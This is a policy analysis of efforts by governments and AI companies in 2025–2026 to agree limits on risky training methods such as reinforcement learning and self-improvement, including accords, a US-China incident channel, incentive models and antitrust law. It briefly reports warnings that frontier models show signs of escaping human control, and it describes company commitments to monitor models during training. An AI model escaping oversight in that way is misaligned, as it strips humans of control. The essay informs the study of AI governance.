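Recombinant DNA research was easier to restrain than germ weapons because few laboratories had mastered the technique, nobody was making money from it yet, and scientists published their work. AI meets some of these conditions better than others.

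Few companies can train a frontier model, which is the best reason to think an agreement is possible. An agreement among them would cover nearly all of the largest pretraining runs, but a shrinking share of reinforcement learning (RL), because other developers can do RL on published models.

AI most clearly fails the condition of low immediate profit. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027. AI stocks fell in the days after company leaders called for a slowdown. However, profit also depends on the training method. A company earns almost nothing by penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, so it could give that up as easily as biologists gave up mirror bacteria. But RL on long tasks produces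 the agents that customers pay for, and full self-improvement might be worth more than any product.

Biologists in 1974 worked largely for credit from their peers, and a scientist who ignored the pause would have had trouble publishing the result. AI companies keep their training methods secret because rivals would copy them. A company that broke an agreement could therefore get the full benefit in secret, as the Soviet Union hoped to do.

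Berg and colleagues also asked for a temporary pause. Most of the work resumed within seven months, and scientists could test whether the danger was real by exposing mice to weakened bacteria. The pauses in RL at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 followed a similar course. Asilomar is therefore a good model for restricting RL, but a worse one for restricting self-improvement, because nobody knows how to build a weakened version that would show what the full one would do. Mirror life is a closer comparison for self-improvement, but companies have already made some progress toward self-improvement and expect to profit from it.

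### Calls from campaigners and heads of government

In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do, or that people must never use it for, and to enforce those limits. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. Two of the organizers, CeSIA and The Future Society, later helped produce the civil-society statement on self-improvement. By early December 2026, governments had not made such an agreement.

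Heads of government backed part of the cause a year later. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) was published on 21 September with 22 signatures and remained open to more. The signatories, some of them foreign ministers, represented the European Commission and twenty countries, including Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories.

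The signatories called on companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crosses capability thresholds. They set no deadline, even for their own governments.

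Two days later, Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face's Clem Delangue briefed the UN Security Council, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre welcomed the leaders' call but wanted each country to act at once. He argued that each should halt work on AI self-improvement and bar companies from its market if they did not meet basic safety requirements.

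Six governments went somewhat further on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI signed, but Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models for risks including loss of control, and to publishing non-sensitive results in a standard format. They also promised to comply throughout a model's life with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize.

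That last promise could one day cover training methods, if an authority adopted a standard about them. The governments' published texts already differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes it among the areas that need immediate results, while the Canadian version leaves it out.

### The White House accord

The leading American companies have made their main joint commitment to the US president. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor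 or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of all of these controls. Each company should also ensure that its models do not hack other systems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", as Basu recounts. The December commitments on auditors added dates to the plan but no penalties.

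The six companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for safety. This promise received little attention, but it may be their most useful one for an agreement on training methods, because it gives them a place to discuss, with the government's approval, which methods to avoid.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced further talks and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to a nuclear hotline and prints both governments' statements. The statements are almost identical, but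 one uses "super intelligence" where the other uses "AI".

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel for these warnings or what would happen after an alert. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the US-China summit brought no major breakthroughs, although some experts valued the new working groups as a way to keep problems from escalating.

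Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would relate more closely to training, but it would still be an exchange of advice.

Trump and Xi agreed at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Joe Biden reached a similar understanding in November 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. Both agreements concern how finished systems are used. They were also easy to accept, because neither military gains much by letting a machine start a war and neither side offered the other a way to check compliance.

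### What China says about losing control

Chinese officials have expressed more concern about losing control of AI than the Trump administration has. In September 2025 a Chinese standards committee issued version 2.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which made preventing loss of control a principle. During the Washington summit, Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI 'comm channel'*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Xi again asked for coordination on safety and Trump again opposed global rules (*Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026).

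That month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?", which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post "Trump on superintelligence", called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

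Such statements show that Chinese officials can discuss the danger openly, which would make it easier for Xi to justify an agreement at home. They do not require any Chinese company to change how it trains models. China also risks little by calling for coordination while the United States refuses, so outsiders cannot yet tell how much China would give up if the United States accepted.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

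Britain hopes to bring both countries into a wider agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. His office announced in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

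Nobody has signed the compact yet. It has an advantage over the Paris declaration because the United States and China both belong to the G20, but the G20 works by consensus and may have to weaken the text until both accept it. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British law on AI, as Business Quarter reported in "Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation". If so, Britain may not regulate the companies' work there until other countries agree.

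None of these initiatives would forbid a particular training method, though some come closer than others.

| Initiative | Consequence of ignoring it | Nearest it comes to a training route |
|---|---|---|
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | None; it is a request to governments | Its organizers' examples include AI that improves itself without human authorization |
| Leaders' call of September 2026 | Criticism | Capability thresholds |
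| Paris declaration | Criticism, or national penalties where a standard becomes law | Standards for a model's whole life |
| White House accord | Embarrassment | Monitoring during training |
| US-China incident channel | Diplomatic protest | None |
| Manchester Compact | Not yet negotiated | Burnham's warning about self-improvement |

### The fear of stopping alone

Martin describes the companies' situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma, in which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Whether it really is one makes a large difference to what an agreement would need. Suppose two companies are deciding whether to use a risky route, and score the possible outcomes from 0 to 4:

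| | Rival avoids the route | Rival uses the route |
|---|---|---|
| Company avoids it | 3 | 0 |
| Company uses it | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If using the route alone is worth 4, the company does better by using it whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise not to use the route will not hold without a penalty. The company gains one point by cheating, so if inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, the penalty would have to be more than two points.

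If the company fears the route enough that using it alone is worth only 2, it prefers to avoid the route as long as its rival does too. The company then needs confidence that its rival will keep its word more than it needs a threat of punishment. If the rival keeps its word with probability p, avoiding the route is worth 3p and using it is worth 2p + (1 − p), so avoiding it is better when p is above one half.

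Agreement is harder with more rivals. If a single cheat spoils the agreement, a company with four rivals needs to be about 84% confident that each will comply, and a company with nine needs to be about 93% confident. The small number of frontier developers therefore makes agreement easier, regardless of what it costs to inspect them.

Anthropic has said it would slow down if rivals verifiably did so, which suggests the second situation. Investors may push the companies back toward the first, because shareholders gain directly from a company's lead but share the harm from a disaster with everyone else. OpenAI put off its share offering because of safety concerns, but the Associated Press reported in November that Anthropic had gone ahead with its own ("Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever").

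Governments face a similar problem, and the form of the limit affects who gains. Suppose the United States leads China by six months. If both accept a ceiling on capability, American companies reach it first and China catches up six months later. If both halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but China's lag grows to a year. The United States should therefore prefer a speed limit like Amodei's, and China should prefer a ceiling like Pachocki's.

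A ban on a single practice would affect the United States and China unequally. A limit on AI-run research would probably hurt American companies more, because they have more computing power to run AI agents. Limits on open-weight release would mainly affect Chinese developers. Negotiators could perhaps trade one limit for the other, although nobody has proposed this publicly.

### What antitrust law allows

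American companies that wanted to agree to avoid a training method would have to consider competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone harmed by one can sue for three times the damage. A promise among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks much like the agreements the law is meant to prevent.

Good intentions do not by themselves protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors cannot justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. One reason to be suspicious of such agreements is that in 1969 the Justice Department accused car manufacturers of conspiring to delay pollution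 controls, a case they settled without admitting the charge. Companies are poorly placed to judge whether their own agreement to hold back research would protect the public or harm it.

Much cooperation is still fairly safe under antitrust law. Each company can decide on its own to stop using a method and say why. Companies can share test methods and incident reports, as long as they don't discuss prices or product plans. They can also jointly ask Congress for a binding limit, because courts generally protect lobbying, even for laws that would reduce competition.

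An agreement to avoid a narrow practice, such as penalizing written reasoning, falls somewhere in between. It would hardly reduce what customers can buy, and the companies could cite evidence that it improves safety. A common cap on pretraining loss or on the pace of research would be much riskier, because its purpose would be to reduce competition over the companies' products.

According to ABC News, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of most of the safe steps, but a shared speed limit would probably need the government's help, which Amodei also wants. Congress could pass an antitrust exemption. The president may also be able to use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defense against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement the government has approved for national defense.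 The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies for the pandemic. Companies can also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would challenge a plan, though its answer would not stop private lawsuits.

In each case the companies would need support from an administration that opposes slowing down, so the legal obstacle to a strong agreement is mainly political.

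### Export controls and the talks with China

The United States already limits sales to China of advanced chips, which every training method needs. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the best that China could buy with a license. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and he guessed that China was many years behind.

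These export controls make an agreement harder. China has reason to suspect that talk of safety is another way to hold it back, especially when Bessent says in the same interview that American companies must keep their lead. Inspectors would also want a register of where every advanced chip is, and Chinese officials might reasonably fear that the United States would use it to enforce the controls. As China makes more of its own chips, foreign suppliers will know less about how many it has.

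The dispute over chips has continued through several meetings. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing, and the chips that Washington had licensed did not ship (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Chips and export controls were still unresolved in November (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

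Chips are the most valuable thing the United States could offer China in an agreement. It could sell more of them to Chinese data centers that accepted monitoring, which would give China a reason to join and inspectors a first set of sites to inspect. The offer will lose its value as Chinese chips improve. For now, the administration seems to see its export controls as protecting the American lead, and weakening them in exchange for an untested inspection system would be hard to defend in Washington.

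### Which agreement is nearest

The agreement closest to being reached is one among the American companies on a narrow practice. Google says it already avoids penalizing written reasoning, and OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that they can hold back risky RL. The companies could turn these practices into common rules at the meetings they promised under the White House accord, plausibly within months. They would lose little revenue and face only moderate legal risk.

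A joint limit on self-improvement or on the pace of progress is much further away. OpenAI and Anthropic still disagree about what to measure, xAI and Meta would have to accept any limit those two agreed on, and the government would probably have to approve it.

Democracies other than the United States are close to agreeing on tests and incident reports, and a few have already promised to do so. Most have no frontier developer to restrain, but they have large markets, and the Netherlands, which signed both the September call and the Paris declaration, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Together they could make access to their customers or equipment depend on how a company trains its models. None of the signatories has threatened to do this so far, and it would risk retaliation from Washington.

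The United States and China are the furthest from an agreement on training routes, although they are talking more often than before. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with tariffs and the trade truce still to settle. A working incident channel and an exchange of testing methods are realistic goals for the next year. Limiting a training method would require Trump to reverse his position or a later president to take a different one. Both governments would also have to let outsiders see far more of their companies' work. An accident could quickly change the governments' minds, as the Hugging Face incident helped change the companies' minds. Without an accident, companies would probably have to reach an agreement first, and it would weaken if Chinese developers caught up by using the routes its members had given up.
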